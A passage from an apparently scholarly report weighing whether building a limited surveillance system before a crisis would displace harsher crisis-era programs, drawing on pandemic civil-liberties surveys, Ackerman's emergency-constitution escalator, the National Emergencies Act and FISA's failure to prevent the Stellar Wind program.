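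The objection that law cannot restrain panicked officials was made against strict judges, but it also applies to preemption. If the objection is right, law cannot protect an early project's legal safeguards either. The case for preemption requires panic to be strong enough to make a new project dangerous but too weak to remove an old project's safeguards. Both could be true, for instance if the safeguards are technical and would take months to remove, but the panic thesis gives no reason to expect this.

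Some of the best measurements of how fear affects support for civil liberties come from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023) analysed about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. Roughly 1,000 people a week in each of 13 countries answered a short survey between March 2020 and January 2021, and more than 13,000 people in seven countries answered a longer one in spring 2020. At the start of the pandemic, an average of 77 per cent of respondents were willing to sacrifice civil liberties, ranging from 42 per cent in Japan to 83 per cent in China.

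To find out whether fear caused this willingness, the researchers first used changes in regional death rates, controlling for region, week and the strictness of local policy. They measured "health insecurity", which covers worry about one's own health, other people's health and overloaded hospitals. A rise of one standard deviation in health insecurity, roughly the difference between an average respondent and a fairly worried one, made people 10.5 percentage points more willing to give up their own rights, 12.9 points more willing to weaken privacy protections and 17.4 points more willing to sacrifice a free press.

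They also ran an experiment within the longer survey. A random half of the respondents saw material about the cost of letting the virus spread, including photographs of overwhelmed hospitals. The researchers estimated that the resulting insecurity raised willingness to give up one's own rights by 16 points and also increased support for surveillance. People in the control group said, on average, that tracking everyone would have to save at least 55 lives before they would support it, and the experiment lowered this number by about 14. People whose insecurity rose were also 22 points more willing to download a contact-tracing app.

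These effects are large for a few pictures and graphics. They are good evidence that fear increases demand for surveillance, but weaker evidence of panic. Alsan and colleagues assume that each person gives up a right once the perceived danger passes some threshold. Fear could increase the perceived danger or reduce the threshold, and they did not try to separate the two. Someone who accepts tracking because they have learned that hospitals are overflowing may be reasoning well. To confirm the panic thesis, researchers would have to show that people overestimated the danger or accepted terms they would reject on calm reflection.

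The averages also hide politically important differences between groups. People with less income or education were less willing to give up rights than better-off people in their countries. Black Americans were also less willing, although the virus hit communities of colour especially hard. If a crisis project mainly burdens outsiders, majority support is a poor guide to how those outsiders feel about it.

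Terrorism may affect people differently from disease, because there is an enemy to punish. Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, reviewed experiments in which psychologists reminded people that they will die. The theory behind the experiments is that such reminders make people hold more firmly to their existing worldview. After 9/11, the reminders at first increased approval of President George W. Bush among both liberals and conservatives. In a later experiment, they increased support for the Patriot Act, the main American antiterrorism law of 2001, among conservatives but not liberals.

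Vermeule concluded that fear has no fixed political direction. It can also produce a "libertarian panic", in which people exaggerate the danger from their own government. Within days of 9/11, more than 150 organisations and 300 law professors signed a statement in defence of civil liberties. He admitted that it is hard to tell panic from prudence in such cases. Laboratory studies that remind people of death have had mixed results, and such a reminder is a weak substitute for living through an attack.

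### Whether governments get what they ask for

Vermeule studied three emergency laws, and in each case the legislature cut back an important request from the executive. Congress passed two of the laws after 9/11, and the British Parliament passed the third after the London bombings of 7 July 2005. He was testing a claim that critics of emergency laws often make, that urgency leads legislatures to give the executive unlimited power.

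| Law | What the executive wanted | What the legislature gave |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force (US, September 2001) | Force against those behind 9/11, and to deter or pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression | Force against those behind 9/11 and those who harboured them |
| Patriot Act (US, October 2001) | Indefinite detention of noncitizens on security grounds, without judicial review | Seven days' detention, with judicial review |
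| Terrorism Act 2006 (UK) | Detention of terrorist suspects without charge for up to 90 days | Up to 28 days, twice the previous limit |

Congress resisted even in the first three days. Minutes before the vote on military force, Senate leaders refused a White House request to add the words "in the United States", which would have let the president use the military against terrorism at home. In Britain, 49 MPs from the governing Labour Party voted against Tony Blair's 90-day proposal and helped cause his first defeat in the House of Commons.

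Vermeule explains these results partly through bargaining theory, in which the more impatient side makes the larger concessions. An emergency puts pressure on legislators, but it can put even more on a president, who will take most of the blame for another attack. During the final talks on the Patriot Act, the White House objected to a sunset provision, which would make some of the new powers expire. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked whether the president would veto the bill over it, and the White House negotiator had to say no.

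Fear did not give Blair a clear public mandate either. Shortly before the vote, a YouGov poll found 72 per cent of the public in favour of the 90-day limit. In a BBC web poll that offered more choices, 41 per cent chose 90 days, 7 per cent 42 days, 24 per cent 28 days and 28 per cent the existing 14 days. So 72 per cent again wanted a longer limit, but 52 per cent wanted no more than 28 days. People choose whether to take part in web polls, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that frightened people may support an extreme measure mainly because nobody has offered them a moderate one.

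Vermeule's evidence is good evidence that legislatures do not simply grant whatever a government requests in an emergency. It is less useful for deciding whether the laws went too far. All three laws gave the executive new powers, and a request inflated by fear may still be excessive after a legislature cuts it in half. Vermeule argues that the governments really wanted what they asked for, since they accepted political damage to pursue it. But his standard is what a rational legislature would have granted, and no one can observe that. He therefore claims only that emergencies have unpredictable effects and do not systematically push powers beyond the right level.

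Even if he is right about that, emergency projects could be more dangerous than calm ones, because tyranny would come from the worst projects, not the average one. Suppose the powers legislatures grant in calm times follow a bell curve around the right level, and a grant becomes dangerous when it is two standard deviations too high. About 2 per cent of grants would then be dangerous. If an emergency doubled the spread without changing the average, about 16 per cent would exceed that same level. These numbers are invented, but the British debate suggests emergency decisions can be arbitrary. When a colleague asked David Winnick, the Labour rebel who proposed the 28-day limit, what it was based on, he replied that doubling the existing 14 days seemed not unreasonable.

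Evidence from calmer times is less favourable to the preemption argument. Vermeule notes that the Bush administration got almost everything it proposed in the Military Commissions Act of 2006, which Congress passed outside an emergency. This may mean that the forces that restrain a president in an emergency had faded by then, but he admits that the administration may also have asked for less. One law cannot settle the matter, but it is a reason to doubt that legislatures are always stricter in calm times.

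All of this evidence concerns public laws, but a surveillance program may begin without one. President Bush authorised Stellar Wind, a secret program of warrantless surveillance, while Congress was still negotiating the Patriot Act. Party rebels and impatient negotiators cannot restrain a program if they don't know it exists. For surveillance, secrecy and deference may therefore be more dangerous than public fear, and three votes in open legislatures provide little evidence about either.

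### Whether emergency powers last

The ratchet thesis is the claim that governments do not fully give back the powers they gain in an emergency. Hanke and Higgs (2001), in *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet*, applied it to the size of government. They wrote that governments pass laws, create agencies and enlarge budgets in wars and depressions, and that many of these changes become permanent. Each new crisis then starts from a higher level, which is why Ackerman (2004) feared that four or five attacks on the scale of 9/11 would devastate civil liberties by 2050.

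Posner and Vermeule objected that the thesis lacks a mechanism that lets powers rise but stops them from falling. They also found implausible its assumption that people keep consenting to emergency changes without allowing for how long those changes will last. They thought long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than repeated emergencies do, and they pointed to an opposite trend, the growth of individual rights.

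Their objection is strongest against a general law of history. It is weaker against the narrower claim that surveillance systems tend to last, because most of their cost comes at the beginning. Once a government has installed the sensors and trained the staff, it can keep the system running fairly cheaply, and the agency that runs it has a reason to defend its budget. But a project begun in calm would last for the same reasons.

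The laws Vermeule studied had different fates. The Patriot Act set many of its more controversial powers to expire in December 2005. Congress extended them several times, then made slight changes, renewed two of the powers for a limited time and made most of the others permanent. In Britain, the government let the 28-day limit lapse in 2011, and the maximum returned to 14 days.

In an earlier version of their pandemic study, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) found that people's willingness to give up liberties changed over time, while its sensitivity to perceived risk stayed fairly constant. This implies that public support for emergency measures should fall when people feel safer. If emergency powers remain anyway, institutions are a more likely explanation than lasting public consent.

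Kim Lane Scheppele, a scholar of law and sociology at Princeton University, found many emergency powers that outlasted the emergencies they were created for in case studies that the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, prepared in the early 1980s. In 1962, Colombia's parliament made all the emergency decrees of 1949 to 1958 permanent. India used special powers from its 1965 emergency again in 1975, for a very different cause. In 1967, Greece used emergency laws written for 1946 to 1950, even though they conflicted with the constitution it had since adopted.

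The Indian and Greek cases complicate the distinction between calm and crisis. If a government creates a power in one emergency and doesn't repeal it, that power is available in the next. A project begun in calm may therefore start in a country that still has parts of earlier crisis projects, and a later government could combine the two.

The ratchet thesis supports the preemption argument only if decisions made in fear are worse than those made in calm, because a society would then keep the worse decisions for decades. The thesis alone is not a reason to start early, since projects begun in calm may last just as long as those begun in a crisis.

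### Old plans and new information

In *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies* (2004), the legal scholar Mark Tushnet agreed with Posner and Vermeule that the evidence for panics and ratchets was weak. He thought emergencies lead to bad policies instead because officials use them to enact what they already wanted. In normal times, opponents hold back an official who would like more control over the population. An emergency softens that opposition, and the official can weaken it further by exaggerating the threat.

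The history of the Patriot Act fits this account. According to Vermeule, opponents pointed out that officials had tried and failed to get many of the administration's proposals through Congress before 9/11. He adds that even well-meaning officials might reuse old proposals in a crisis, since they have no time to write new laws and an imperfect answer may be better than a late one.

If Tushnet is right, officials may have carefully designed a crisis project years before the crisis and waited for a chance to use it. The crisis then makes the project more dangerous by removing the opposition that had blocked it. This gives some support to building early, but only if the early project has to go through ordinary politics. An agency that plans a system in private during a calm period has time to design it well but doesn't have to persuade anyone who might object.

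Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, accepted that emergencies widen what is politically possible, but replied that the results are often good. They credited the American Civil War with the emancipation of the slaves, and the Great Depression with social security and labour regulation. They saw no reason to think politicians become more cynical in an emergency than in normal times. People may even pay more attention to the common good.

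Their examples show that a crisis can break up an unjust status quo, but most are social reforms that gave people rights or benefits, so they are less reassuring about powers of control. In the same period of American history, the government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent during the Second World War. Selected examples, whether good or bad, cannot show how often emergency security measures turn out well.

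Their point about information matters more for surveillance. The 9/11 attacks showed that airline security had wrongly assumed hijackers would not kill themselves and could not fly a plane. Before a crisis, the builders of a standby system against Bostrom's black balls do not know which technology to fear, so they have to prepare to watch almost everything. After an attack, a government might know that it needs to track one pathogen or a few pieces of laboratory equipment. A crisis project could then be narrower than an early one, and a narrow system is less useful to a tyrant. But a frightened government may ignore this information and build a broad system anyway.

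A crisis can also make people pay closer attention to what governments do. *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, by Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, reports an experiment with 8,206 people in five Western democracies. A random group read about how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain COVID-19, and became less willing to give up their own rights and more worried that the loss would last. Their general support for democratic procedures, which health risks had weakened, did not increase. Information about abuse may therefore undo only some of the effects of fear.

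People can only react to abuses they hear about. Scheppele found that in emergencies, governments tend to become less transparent while watching their citizens more closely. This is one stage of what she calls the "emergency script", a course that most of the emergencies in the case studies followed. Power concentrates in the executive, and the military takes over civilian tasks. The government then shortens legal procedures, detains people without trial and restricts speech. In later stages, it may attack imagined enemies before they have done anything.

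The first stage of this pattern is the most troubling for the preemption argument because executives did not always seize their powers suddenly. In some cases, a functioning parliament had already passed ordinary legislation giving the executive standby powers to use whenever the executive thought it necessary. In others, the legislature had been growing weaker for years, and the crisis completed the process.

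The case studies cover countries that did have emergencies, so they cannot show how many standby laws remained unused or worked as intended. The powers were also legal ones and lacked the technical safeguards Bostrom has in mind. But the cases show that preparing a power in calm times does not by itself make it safe. If a parliament builds a surveillance system in a quiet year and lets the executive decide when to switch it on, it recreates one of the arrangements that Scheppele's emergencies began from.

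## Whether rules made in calm can bind a frightened government

Some of the standby laws in Scheppele's cases let the executive decide when to use them. A legislature could write a stricter law, and the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed one in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). His law would allow harsh emergency powers but make them very hard to keep. The proposal is a complete legal version of the preemption argument, although Ackerman wrote it fifteen years before Bostrom's article and was mainly concerned with detention, not surveillance.

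Ackerman wanted the US Congress to pass a framework statute, a law that sets in advance how the government will make certain later decisions. After a terrorist attack, the statute would let the government briefly detain suspects without the evidence that criminal law normally requires. Without it, he expected politicians to add repressive laws after each attack and leave them in force. In this report's terms, the framework statute is the early project and the permanent repression is the crisis project.

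Ackerman did not think that a strict defence of every right would hold after a major attack. A government that seemed paralysed would lose public support, and politicians who disregarded civil liberties would win applause. Terrorists might kill hundreds of thousands of people, but he thought they could not replace the government of an established democracy. An attack does political damage because citizens stop believing the state can protect them. He therefore gave emergency powers a "reassurance function" of showing frightened people that the government is acting to prevent a second strike. He worried that a government using emergency powers for this purpose would be too strong in the long run.

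### How the escalator works

The central device is a "supermajoritarian escalator", under which each renewal of the state of emergency needs votes from a larger share of the legislature than the one before.

| Stage | Who has to agree | How long the approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The president alone | One week if the legislature is sitting, two at most if it is not |
| First vote | A simple majority | Two months (Ackerman also allows three) |
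| Second vote | 60 per cent | Two months |
| Third vote | 70 per cent | Two months |
| Every later vote | 80 per cent | Two months |

The emergency ends unless the next vote extends it. Little more than six months after the attack, 21 of the 100 US senators could end it by voting against an extension, even if the other 79 wanted it to continue. In a shorter version for The American Prospect, Ackerman wrote that he was not committed to the exact figures.

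The president could declare an emergency only after an actual attack that killed many civilians and threatened more large-scale attacks. Ackerman rejected a looser trigger, a "clear and present danger", because security services always describe threats as serious and mark their reports secret, so outsiders could not check the claim. This rule sharply limits what the scheme can do about Bostrom's problem, because a surveillance system has to be running before the first attack to prevent it, and Ackerman's trigger would keep it off until after that attack.

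The escalator gives the executive a new reason to hide its mistakes, since party loyalty alone will not produce a 70 or 80 per cent vote. To counter this, Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority of seats on the oversight committees. The governing party would choose each chair from three opposition nominees. The executive would have to give the committees complete and immediate access to its documents. The committees would report to the legislature before each vote, in secret session if necessary. After the emergency, an inquiry led by the opposition would publish its findings within a year.

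Other rules limit the powers themselves. The government could not impose censorship or change the basic laws that organise the legislature, the courts and the executive. It could hold a suspect for at most 45 or 60 days without an effective remedy in court, and it would owe compensation to innocent people caught in its dragnets.

Ackerman expected the escalator to work because legislators could vote for the emergency in the first week, when opposing it would be politically dangerous, and vote against it months later without looking weak. To see whether enough of them would switch, he looked at the American Civil Liberties Union's ratings of the Congress that passed the Patriot Act. In the House of Representatives, 115 members had sided with the ACLU on 80 per cent of the issues it scored, and 88 votes would be enough to block a renewal that needed 80 per cent support. But members cast most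 of those votes on other subjects, and a vote to end an emergency while another attack still seems possible would be harder.

The idea has precedents. In the Roman Republic, a consul could appoint a dictator in a crisis but could not appoint himself, and the dictator had to leave office within six months. Ackerman reports that Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years and that none of them broke this limit. After years of emergency rule under apartheid, South Africa put a simpler escalator in its new constitution. A majority of parliament can approve an emergency for 21 days and then extend it by up to three months, but every later extension needs 60 per cent. In 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 per cent, so it could have met that threshold without opposition votes, a situation Ackerman's higher steps are meant to address.

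### Making emergency powers respectable

Ackerman himself raised the objection: "If you build it, they will come." Once a special procedure exists, officials may use it for moderate crises that they would otherwise have left to the police and the criminal courts. In the model, an early project may therefore raise c, the chance of a crisis in which the government turns to extraordinary powers.

His answer depended on how often attacks would come. If a serious emergency arose only once or twice in a lifetime, he was willing to leave the matter to judges, who tend to defer to the government during a crisis and regret it afterwards. He thought that emergencies had been this rare only by luck, and that globalisation and smaller, cheaper weapons would now make attacks like those of 11 September 2001 recur too often for the courts to recover in between. The United States suffered no other attack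 on that scale in the next two decades, which is some evidence against his forecast, though a reasonable forecast about rare events may not come true within twenty years.

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), the constitutional scholars Tribe and Gudridge called Ackerman's proposal brave but vague. They compared it with a problem that Justice Robert Jackson faced in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), when the Supreme Court upheld a military order against Japanese Americans. Jackson dissented. He did not want judges to obstruct the army in wartime, but he also did not want them to approve what it did, because later governments could use the approval like "a loaded weapon". According to Tribe and Gudridge, Jackson never found a scheme that could achieve both aims, and Ackerman's was the most ambitious of many later attempts to reconcile these seemingly incompatible aims.

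Jackson's problem is harder for a framework statute, because the statute approves emergency measures before anyone knows what they will be used for. Posner and Vermeule, in *Inside or Outside the System?* (2013), argued that nobody can keep emergency action separate from ordinary law. If judges decline to rule on what the army does, their refusal becomes a precedent for refusing next time. By the same reasoning, a statute that allows mass detention for six months also establishes that a constitutional government may use mass detention. Ackerman would reply that governments already do it, without limits. Whether the statute adds to the danger or contains it again depends on the baseline used for comparison.

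A review in The New York Review of Books made a more practical objection, calling the scheme "little more than a flawed preventive detention law" and pointing out that it would not stop officials from claiming extraordinary powers under other laws. In this report's terms, the reviewer was predicting addition, in which the government would take the new detention power and keep looking for others.

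Ackerman applied his proposal to the case of José Padilla, an American citizen whom the government suspected of terrorism. President Bush, relying on his authority as commander in chief, held Padilla in a military prison as an "enemy combatant" for more than three years before prosecutors charged him with a crime. If Congress had passed Ackerman's statute in the 1990s, he argued, the government might still have detained Padilla after 9/11, but within months it would have needed 80 per cent votes to keep the emergency going, and it would have had to charge or release him. He thought the Supreme Court would have had little trouble rejecting a president's attempt to get around such a carefully built law. In *This Is Not a War* (2004), a reply to his critics, he defended a limited state of emergency as a safeguard against officials who treat terrorism as a war and so claim wartime powers.

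On this argument, the early project would make the crisis project harder to build because judges find it easier to say no when they have a clear statute. This is plausible, but it relies heavily on the courts, and Ackerman wanted a statute because he did not trust judges to manage a panic by themselves.

### Vermeule's objection

Vermeule (2006) argued in *Self-Defeating Proposals* that the problem Ackerman describes would also defeat his solution. Ackerman wants a statute because he expects presidents to exploit emergencies and legislators to panic. But Congress can repeal a statute by a simple majority. Legislators frightened enough to give the president unlimited powers are also frightened enough to repeal a law that stands in the way, and an opportunistic president will tell them that the law is a dangerous technicality. Posner and Vermeule later restated this argument.

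Posner and Vermeule saw this as an example of a common mistake. A scholar explains a problem by assuming that officials are selfish or irrational, then proposes a solution that those officials would adopt only if they were wise and public-spirited. Economists had found a similar error in their own field and called it the determinacy paradox. Early welfare economists advised a government they assumed was benevolent. Later economists explained bad policy by the self-interest of officials, which left it unclear why those officials would listen to the advice.

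Ackerman had foreseen that Congress might try to repeal the statute. He imagined the Senate voting 75 to 25 to extend an emergency after a disaster. The motion fails because it needs 80 votes, and the majority then tries to repeal the statute. He thought many senators who would readily vote for two more months of emergency would hesitate to destroy a safeguard that an earlier Congress had adopted in calmer times against this kind of panic. He admitted there were no guarantees.

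By his numbers, hesitation would defeat a repeal that requires a simple majority only if at least 26 of the 75 senators who wanted the extension, more than a third, voted against repeal. Under the Senate's usual rule that 60 votes are needed to end a debate, 16 would be enough, though a majority of senators can change that rule too.

Timing strengthens Ackerman's position. In the first weeks, when legislators are most afraid, the statute gives the president a detention power at once and requires only a majority to continue it, so nobody has much reason to repeal it. It becomes a serious obstacle after four to six months, when the fear may have faded. If people behave as they did in the pandemic surveys by Alsan and colleagues, support for repeal would fade too. Vermeule's objection is strongest when attacks continue, and Ackerman conceded that no legal structure would protect civil liberties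 through years of frequent attacks.

The same defence does not protect Ackerman's scheme against opportunism, because a president's ambition may persist after the public calms down. If the president's party controls Congress and follows the president, it can repeal the statute at any time.

In *Getting Substantive*, Barzun (2013) replied that Posner and Vermeule, who claimed only to check other people's arguments for consistency, relied on disputed philosophical and empirical premises of their own and so committed the fallacy they found in others. This matters for Ackerman's proposal, which contradicts itself only if the legislators who pass the statute think in the same way as those who later face the attack. Whether fear changes people that much is an empirical question.

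But Ackerman faces another difficulty, because legislators calm enough to judge well may not care enough to act. Posner and Vermeule cite the political theorist Jon Elster's observation that countries tend to rewrite their constitutions during emergencies, because only then are people aroused enough to debate fundamental law.

### The National Emergencies Act

Congress did pass a framework statute in a period without a major security crisis, and there is now half a century of experience with it. By the early 1970s, the United States had been under a state of emergency for about forty years. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one over the banking crisis in 1933, and Harry Truman another over the Korean War in 1950. Richard Nixon added two, over a postal strike and the balance of payments. All four were still in effect, and the Kennedy administration had used Truman's as a legal basis for an embargo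 on Cuba. A Senate committee warned that the powers available to the president were enough to "control the lives of all American citizens".

According to the Cato Institute, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 closed these four emergencies and set rules for new ones. The president had to declare an emergency formally and name the laws he intended to use. Each declaration expired after a year unless the president renewed it. The Act also required the president to report to Congress on emergency orders and spending, and required each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. Most importantly, a majority of both houses could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature.

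The Supreme Court removed this last power in 1983. In *INS v. Chadha*, a case about immigration, it held that Congress cannot overrule the executive through resolutions that never go to the president for signature or veto. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so if every senator votes, 34 can keep an emergency in force, whereas under Ackerman's scheme 21 could end one.

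Ackerman found that the other rules had done little by 2004. Neither house had ever met for the six-monthly review, and the courts offered no remedy. Presidents sent perfunctory reports and renewed declarations year after year. In November 2001, President Bush renewed a 22-year-old emergency over Iran. According to *Manufactured Emergencies*, a 2020 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, the country had by then been in one state of emergency or another for forty years. By the mid-2020s, more than forty declared emergencies were in force.

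That number is less alarming than it sounds, because most of these emergencies provide a legal basis for economic sanctions, and before 9/11 no president had used the Act's framework to detain suspects. But it does show that the expiry rule failed. Under that rule, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, so the decision rests with the person who benefits from renewal.

The clearest test came in 2019. President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border on 15 February, after Congress refused him the money he wanted for a wall. The Niskanen Center noted at the time that both houses voted to end it, including a Senate controlled by his own party. Under the Act as Congress wrote it in 1976, that vote would have ended the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. Congress had more success in 2023, when, according to the Heritage Foundation's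 *The Constitution and Emergencies*, it passed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency despite President Biden's opposition. Biden signed it, but he had already planned to end the emergency about a month later.

This history only partly supports Vermeule. A court ruling weakened the Act, and legislators neglected the rest of it in calm years, but no frightened Congress repealed it. A framework statute may be at greater risk in ordinary times than in a crisis, and a standby surveillance system could go through decades of ordinary times before its first crisis.

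Ackerman's escalator would avoid the defect that *Chadha* exposed, because an emergency would end unless Congress approved it, leaving the president nothing to veto. In 1975 the House rejected a similar rule, an amendment under which an emergency would have lapsed after thirty days unless Congress voted to extend it. Calm gave the drafters time to write good rules, but it also gave the executive time to weaken them. Ackerman writes that the executive and its supporters in Congress blocked every serious limit on the president's power to declare emergencies.

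### Reckless and restrained officials

In the debate over solar geoengineering, each side has accused the other of inconsistency about how governments will behave. Defenders say the technology may be needed because governments have failed in their moral duty to cut emissions, but they often assume that governments would use it responsibly. Critics expect governments to misuse it, but assume that the same governments could manage an extremely fast and expensive change of energy systems. A sound argument on either side needs roughly accurate and mutually consistent assumptions about future political actors.

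The argument for preemption is open to the same charge. Its defenders say a crisis project is likely and dangerous because officials will act rashly and ignore rights. They also say a limited system built earlier is likely to displace that project, because officials will find it ready for use and leave its limits in place. If these are the same officials, the defenders need to explain why they would be reckless in one case and restrained in the other.

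Critics of preemption can make the opposite mistake by assuming officials will show restraint only when that helps their argument. They may expect officials to abuse any surveillance system, but also expect them not to build one after a catastrophe as long as nobody has started early. Vermeule's objection also applies to these critics. If frightened legislators can repeal a framework statute, they can also repeal a ban on surveillance, though after a ban they would at least have no working system to switch on.

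The model can show how much harm inconsistency does. In its first case, the early project lowered the risk of tyranny from 6 to 4.3 per cent. That case treated the 30 per cent chance of a crisis project and the 60 per cent chance that an early system would displace it as unrelated. Suppose instead that half of all possible future governments are reckless and half are restrained. A reckless government has a 54 per cent chance of starting a crisis project if there is no early system, and a 20 per cent chance of being content with an early system if there is one. For a restrained government, the figures are 6 and 100 per cent. The averages are still 30 and 60 per cent, and the other invented numbers stay the same.

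The early project now lowers the overall risk only to 5.7 per cent. Under reckless governments, the risk falls from 10.8 to 10.1 per cent, because they usually build the crisis project anyway. Under restrained governments, it rises from 1.2 to 1.3 per cent, because they would seldom have built the crisis project and the early system carries some risk of its own. Most of the benefit in the original calculation came from averaging two kinds of official as if they served in the same government, which they do not.

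### The quickest adequate tool

A defender of preemption can repair the argument by supposing that officials have a single motive after an attack, which is to get a working system quickly. If nothing is ready, they will rush to build a crude one. But they will use an adequate system that already exists, even if they don't value its safeguards, because that is faster than building another.

This fits Posner and Vermeule's view that the most coherent way to avoid the fallacy is to recommend only what officials would find in their own interest. It also makes a large difference in the model. If hasty governments have the same 54 per cent chance of starting a crisis project, but a 90 per cent chance of settling for an early system when they have one, the careful project lowers their risk of tyranny from 10.8 to 4.5 per cent.

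There is some evidence that officials in a crisis reach for whatever is available. The Patriot Act reused old proposals, and the Kennedy administration used the emergency declared over Korea against Cuba. The Cuban case is less comforting, because officials may also use a tool for a purpose its builders never intended, and an idle surveillance system would be a very convenient tool.

The history of detention powers is also mixed. In 1950 Congress passed the Emergency Detention Act, which allowed the government, during an "Internal Security Emergency", to detain people it had reasonable grounds to believe would probably commit espionage or sabotage. No president used it, although the Cold War offered occasions to stretch it, and Congress repealed it in 1971. When President Bush wanted to hold suspects after 9/11, he found what Ackerman calls an empty statutory cupboard and claimed the power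 as commander in chief. A defender of preemption could say that the president claimed an unlimited power because no limited one was available. A critic could answer that the lack of a statute helped Padilla. In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that the president could not hold him without authority from Congress, which a standby detention law might have supplied.

The repair also works only if officials consider the early system adequate just after an attack that it may have failed to prevent. Ackerman expected security services to respond then by shifting the blame for their mistakes and striking out aggressively, often without knowing whom to look for. If the government also has to do something large and visible to calm the public, as his reassurance function implies, quietly turning up a system that people already know about may not be enough. A formal declaration of emergency, with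 a vote in Congress, is a more effective public display.

Tushnet worried about officials who wanted more power before the crisis began, and haste cannot explain their conduct either. They may use the early system because it is ready but keep asking for a larger one, because they always wanted more than an adequate response to the attack.

Even officials who are only in a hurry may find that the quickest tool is the early system without its safeguards. They will probably tolerate a consent rule that delays a search by an hour, but if it prevents a search they consider vital, they will compare how long it would take to remove the rule or to build a system without it. Removing the rule will usually be much faster. Officials would face the same choice under Ackerman's statute when a renewal fails. Until then, the statute is the fastest lawful way to detain suspects. Afterwards, a president who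 still wants to hold them can ask Congress for a repeal or claim the power to do so as commander in chief, which takes no longer than signing an order.

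## When an early project replaces a later one and when it adds to it

A president who can bypass a detention law by signing an order can bypass a surveillance system the same way. The crisis project would then add to the early one instead of being replaced by it.

Many real cases fall between displacement and addition. An agency may use the old system for some tasks and a new one for the rest, or make do with the old one for six months and then ask for more. The number d in the model doesn't cover these cases, because it is defined as though displacement either happens or doesn't. It is more informative to compare the size of the crisis project with what it would have been without the early one. Suppose a frightened government with no existing system would have built one to monitor ten million people. If it already has a limited system and adds one that monitors two million, the early project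 has displaced most of the crisis project. If it still adds one for ten million, or for twelve million because the early project's engineers made the work easier, the early project has displaced none of it.

### How displacement could work

Officials may be content with the early system because it does what they want. This is most likely when they can tell that it gives them enough. After a terrorist attack they usually can't, since no amount of monitoring can prove that there is no second plot. They can also blame any later failure on too little data. The early system will also disappoint them if they want something its safeguards forbid.

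The early system has an advantage in the first weeks of a crisis, when it may be the quickest adequate tool. The advantage shrinks as the crisis goes on. A program that takes two years to build can't compete in the first month, but it can if people are still afraid when it is finished. A head start therefore helps least when attacks continue and governments respond over several years, which is when preemption matters most.

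An early project may also hold the money and skilled staff that a crisis project would need. Emergency spending can quickly solve the shortage of money. Skilled people remain scarce, but a government can transfer them to the crisis project, and the early project will then have trained its workforce. The early project's managers would probably resist a rival system run by another agency, but they have much less reason to resist a larger version of their own.

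A law could make the early system the only permitted route, but Vermeule's objection to Ackerman applies here because a frightened legislature can amend the law. The executive can also claim a constitutional power that no statute can limit, or interpret the statute so that it doesn't cover the new program, and secrecy makes both easier.

Finally, the early system may reassure the public, so that voters do not demand another. People must know that the system exists and believe that it works, and an attack that it failed to prevent gives them a reason to doubt it. Attackers can also use publicity about the system to learn what to avoid. An agency that keeps its methods secret to catch more plotters reassures the public less.

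### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act

The United States tried the legal route in 1978, when Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) after investigations exposed decades of warrantless spying on Americans. The Act created a secret court that could approve electronic surveillance inside the country if it found probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Congress made the statutory procedures the "exclusive means" of conducting such surveillance and made it a crime to bypass them.

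The drafters had also planned for emergencies. The law professors Cole and Lederman (2006) pointed out in *The National Security Agency's Domestic Spying Program* that officials could start listening before they had a court order if they applied for one within 72 hours (24 hours until the end of 2001). After a declaration of war, the president could also order surveillance without the court for fifteen days, which gave Congress time to consider changing the law. FISA therefore had several features of an early project. Legislators wrote it outside a security crisis, it allowed powerful surveillance under safeguards, and it was supposed to rule out any alternative. Unlike Bostrom's standby capability, it was a set of rules for equipment already in daily use.

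According to the Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, at first used the powers it already had. This lasted less than a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, asked the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, whether the agency could do more. Hayden said not under existing law. Tenet then asked what he might do with more authority, and Hayden listed what would be useful and technically possible. This list became the basis of the program known as Stellar Wind.

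President Bush authorised the NSA program on 4 October 2001. According to Levinson-Waldman's *NSA Surveillance in the War on Terror*, the agency collected the content of some international calls and emails without court orders, and metadata (records of who contacted whom and when) on a much larger scale, also without court orders. Calls that began or ended in the United States came to more than 37 billion minutes a year, and telephone companies gave the agency access to over 80 per cent of them. By January 2007, it had selected nearly 38,000 telephone numbers and email addresses for content collection. The president renewed the program about every 45 days, each time finding that an extraordinary emergency still existed.

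FISA failed to displace Stellar Wind partly because it did not meet the demand. A court that approves targets one by one is poorly suited to a program that collects records in bulk to discover who the targets are. John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, saw a related problem in FISA's requirement that applications describe the "places" under surveillance, according to a passage that the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2016) later released. FISA's emergency rules didn't help, because they gave officials more time to apply to the court without changing what the court could approve.

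The exclusivity clause did not stop the program either. Yoo's memorandum of 2 November 2001, the first legal opinion that directly supported the program, came about four weeks after the program began. According to the inspectors general, quoted in Consortium News, Yoo accepted that FISA "purports to be the exclusive statutory means" of foreign intelligence surveillance, but argued that reading it this way would unconstitutionally infringe the president's powers.

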